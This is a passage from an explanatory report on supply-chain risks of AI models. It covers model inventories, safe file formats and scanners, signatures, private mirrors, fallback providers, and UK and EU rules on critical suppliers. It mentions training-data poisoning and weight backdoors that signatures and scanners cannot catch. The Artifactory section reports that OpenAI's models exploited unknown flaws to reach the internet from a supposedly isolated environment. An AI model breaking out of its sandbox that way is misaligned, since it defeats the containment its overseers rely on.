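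Projects also tend to keep old models. Among projects whose number of models grew, the typical one ended with twice as many as it started with. Not all of these models are used in the product itself. Of the 328 changes that developers explained, 107 concerned testing or evaluation, often adding a small model to check whether the software works. Finding an affected model in the code therefore may not show whether customers depend on it.

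Banyongrakkul and colleagues recommend that developers keep an inventory of their models, with each one's role and the tests it has passed. Software companies already keep similar lists, called software bills of materials, for the libraries they use. Marlpit's inventory would have three entries, each with the publisher, the version, the base model and the features that use it. The entries for the two downloaded models would also include saved fingerprints.

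An inventory of the models a company uses shortens the response when something goes wrong, though it doesn't prevent the problem. The companies in HiddenLayer's 2024 survey reported an average of 1,689 models in production. If an engineer needed ten minutes to check each one by hand, checking them all after a warning about a single base model would take about seven working weeks. An inventory will still miss a model hidden inside purchased software, and it won't show the origin of a derivative whose publisher left the base-model field empty.

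Both studies cover open-source projects, mostly popular or well-maintained ones. Companies' private code could be better organised, because some companies have auditors, or worse, because no outsider reads it.

### Safe formats and scanners

Publishing a model in a format that holds only data, such as Safetensors, takes almost no extra work. A company that needs an older model in pickle format can convert it once on an isolated machine, then use the converted copy. Both measures protect against code hidden in the weight file, but not against altered weights or a separate malicious program.

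Scanners are most useful for files that can still carry code. Their main drawback is the staff time spent on false alarms. A scanner may also have flaws that let malware through. JFrog found three critical flaws in PickleScan, a scanner for pickle files, according to a summary on SecuritySenses. Even a perfect scanner of this kind would miss a backdoor in the weights, because it looks for dangerous instructions and such a backdoor contains none.

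### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check that a model's files are exactly the ones its publisher approved. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of the files, using a public formula whose result changes completely if even one bit of the files changes. It then combines the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the files, but can't produce a valid signature for other files.

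A saved fingerprint gives the same assurance, but only for one version. A signature also works for later versions, so Marlpit could accept an update from the university lab and still reject one from a thief who had stolen the lab's Hugging Face password but not its private key.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed those exact files. It can't show that the model is free of backdoors. If an attacker slips 250 poisoned documents into a developer's training data, the developer will sign the resulting model in good faith, and every copy will pass the check. An impostor can also sign a malicious model with its own key, so users need a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to whom.

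A developer's signature on a model doesn't carry over to derivatives of that model. Compressing a model changes its files, so the original developer's signature no longer matches the files of Marlpit's everyday chatbot. The volunteer would have to sign the compressed copy, which would prove that it came from the volunteer but not that it was faithful to the original.

Signing a model takes negligible computing power. It is harder to keep the private key safe, preferably somewhere other than the hub, where the July intruder stole a signing key. There seems to be no good count of how many public models are signed or how many users check the signatures.

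The table compares three precautions for Marlpit's embedding model, assuming that it took each one while the model was still in its original state.

| What goes wrong | Pin to a commit hash | Check of the lab's signature | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uploads new weights from the lab's account | Protects | Protects, unless the thief also has the private key | Protects |
| An intruder swaps the file stored at the hub | Protects only with a saved fingerprint | Protects | Protects |
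| A stranger registers the lab's abandoned name | The download fails, so nothing bad arrives | Protects, if Marlpit kept the lab's public key | Protects |
| The lab deletes the model | No help for a new machine | No help | Protects |
| An intruder alters Marlpit's private copy | No help | Protects, if the software checks at every start | Fails |
| The weights had a hidden flaw from the start | No help | No help | No help |

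### Private mirrors and the Artifactory flaws

A private mirror is a company's own server that stores copies of outside software and models for its other machines to download. The copies remain available when the hub is down or a publisher deletes a model. A mirror that fetches whatever programmers request will also fetch bad files, so it works best if staff approve each model first. The company pays for that staff time, storage and maintenance.

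Many companies use the same mirror software, which makes it a shared component too. One of the best-known products is JFrog's Artifactory. On 27 July 2026, JFrog disclosed 13 security flaws in it, eight of which it rated high-severity, and it disclosed another 30 in August. One of the August flaws let an attacker without an account put untrusted content into the mirror's cache, and other machines might then download it.

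Another flaw let users tamper with the information about a package without changing the package itself. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Oligo found this flaw and told JFrog about it in June. A company that inspected only the stored files would have seen nothing wrong. Oligo's examples involved ordinary software packages, so it is less certain that the same attack would have worked on models.

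The most serious flaw became public on 28 August. With Artifactory's default settings, anyone who could reach the server over a network might have been able to become its administrator. Reports soon followed that attackers were using it, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), and on 2 September the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Nine days later CISA added two more, including one from the July batch.

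Artifactory also played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory and used them to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. JFrog fixed the flaws for its cloud customers, but customers who ran their own copies had to install the update themselves.

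A thousand companies with private mirrors of a model may rely on only a few different programs to protect their copies. Mirrors still reduce the risk, because an attacker has to reach each company's server, and many of those servers aren't exposed to the internet. Marlpit has only two downloaded models, so it doesn't need a product like Artifactory. It could keep the files in two separate storage accounts and their fingerprints somewhere else, for a few pounds a month.

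### A second provider

A fallback is a second model or provider that can take over from the first. It protects mainly against outages and withdrawn access, and how well it works depends largely on whether anyone has tested it.

The most dependable arrangement is to use both providers all the time. Form3, a British payments company, runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Problems show up early because both sides handle real work every day, but everything needs maintaining and testing twice. A cheaper option for Marlpit would be to send the same 200 test questions to its backup chatbot every month. At a minute per answer, a lawyer would need a little over three hours to check them.

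Marlpit could also have a fallback for its embedding model by processing every document with two models and storing both sets of results. With 20 million passages and 1,024 numbers per passage, each taking up four bytes, the second set would need about 82 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. In an emergency, Marlpit could then switch models in minutes instead of reprocessing everything, but it would have another publisher to monitor.

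In Yasmin and colleagues' sample, 149 of the 401 projects (37%) had interchangeable models, or about 72% of the projects that used more than one model. But a project counted even if it only let the user choose from a list of models, so few may be able to switch automatically. The researchers also looked closely at 135 projects with several models, and in 76% of them the interchangeable models came from the same family. A replacement from the same family helps if a publisher deletes one model, but much less if the whole family has a flaw.

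Developers also have little practice at switching. Only 44 of the 1,426 model changes that Banyongrakkul and colleagues recorded replaced one model with another. The most common documented reason was to save computing power or storage, and developers made a few replacements because of new restrictions. One developer switched embedding models because the old one had begun to require users to have an account and accept a licence.

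### Supervision of critical suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to manage technology risks, report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on, and then supervise those suppliers directly.

The EU's three financial authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. They began with the data in the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PwC Legal says they considered how much the financial system relied on each supplier and how hard it would be to replace. Each listed supplier must set up a point of contact for the authorities and pay an annual fee, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who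 are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* No second list seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

Britain's regime for critical third parties works similarly. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly supervise them. The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The second group, announced on 17 November, consists of BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

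| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated by November 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Clouds with large model catalogues | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |
| Model hubs | None | None |

The authorities chose Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their importance as cloud providers, although all three also develop AI models. British supervision covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system. The Treasury describes these generally as "certain technology platforms", so it is unclear whether they include model catalogues like Bedrock or Foundry.

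The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate critical AI and cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. The Treasury expects the number of designated providers to stay small.

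A model hub is less likely to appear on the EU's list, because the authorities identify suppliers starting from contracts. A bank that downloads a free model from Hugging Face may have no contract to enter in its register. If the bank buys software from a company like Marlpit, the register will list that company, but probably not the volunteer who compressed its chatbot. The authorities could therefore have good data on paid suppliers and almost none on free ones.

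For now, the EU's authorities influence AI developers mainly through the developers' customers. In July 2026 the authorities published expectations for how financial firms should handle the risks of the most advanced models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that these expectations create no new legal duties for AI developers. However, DORA requires financial firms to put certain terms in their technology contracts, including rights to audit the supplier, end the contract and get data back. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small one has less bargaining power.

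Suppliers' failures are a good reason to supervise them. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them (roughly 980) began with a supplier's failure, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Many of those 980 may have come from the same few failures, and two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. It is too early to tell whether designation makes suppliers more reliable. It helps companies outside finance only when they use a cloud region that has been made safer for banks.

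### The AI Act and the cloud market

The EU's AI Act addresses a different problem, that customers often know little about the models they build on. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide up-to-date documentation of what the model can and can't do to companies that build on it. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

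If Marlpit sold its tool in the EU, it would be entitled to this information about its hosted chatbot. It might get nothing about the everyday chatbot, depending on the original model's licence, and probably nothing about the embedding model, which does too narrow a job to count as general-purpose. The exemption makes sense for volunteers and universities, which might stop publishing if they had to write formal documentation, but it also covers many of the open models with the most derivatives. The article also sets no minimum notice period for retiring a model, so better-informed customers could still lose one suddenly.

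Competition rules are meant to make switching between clouds cheaper. Britain is relying on voluntary changes by Microsoft and Amazon for now, but the EU's Data Act is due to ban most switching charges from January 2027.

Charges for moving data out of a cloud matter far more to customers with a lot of data. If a cloud charged ten cents a gigabyte, moving one set of Marlpit's passage lists would cost about $8, while a bank moving 10 million gigabytes would pay $1 million. Marlpit's main expense in moving would be its engineers' time, which a ban on these charges wouldn't reduce. Rules that made rival clouds' services work alike would help Marlpit more, but they are harder to write and enforce.

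### Diversify or secure

Some people would reduce the risk by spreading customers across more suppliers, as competition rules do. Others would make the existing large suppliers safer, as the British and EU lists of critical suppliers do. The two approaches can work together, but they draw on the same money and attention.

One argument for securing large suppliers is cost. If 1,000 companies each spent £20,000 a year on a tested backup, the total of £20 million could instead pay for a large security team at a hub. The Artifactory flaws also support securing suppliers, since JFrog's cloud customers didn't have to install the fixes themselves. JFrog has an interest in making this argument because it sells the cloud service, but the later attacks suggest that slow updates are dangerous.

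The cost comparison is hard to act on because no mechanism exists to collect £20,000 from each company and give it to the hub, and most users of public models pay nothing. Official designation could also make a large supplier look like the safe choice and draw even more customers to it.

Supporters of diversification have their own commercial interests. Verdict reports that 71.2% of British cloud providers called for urgent action on competition in a March 2026 survey for the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group. Many of those providers would gain customers from it. Their case is stronger on outages than on attacks, because a second supplier helps most in an ordinary breakdown, while the security advantages of a large platform mostly concern attacks. About half of the major incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025 were system failures, and only a tenth were cyber incidents. Attacks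 could still cause much of the total harm if a rare one did more damage than hundreds of brief outages.

The disagreement also depends on whether the second supplier is really separate. Form3 offers its customers protection against the failure of any one cloud, so they don't have to arrange it themselves. But so many firms now rely on Form3 that the Treasury has designated it critical, and a faulty update to its own software could affect its service on every cloud at once.

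Better security doesn't help a customer whose supplier withdraws, whether by choice or on its government's orders. Cursor would have lost its contract with OpenAI however well OpenAI had guarded its models. A company that relies on hosted models therefore needs a second supplier, even if the first is secure. Hugging Face is harder to replace, because no other public hub outside China offers a comparable range of models. A company can keep private copies of the models it already uses, but most developers will keep going to Hugging Face for new ones, so for some years its security will matter more than any plan to replace it.
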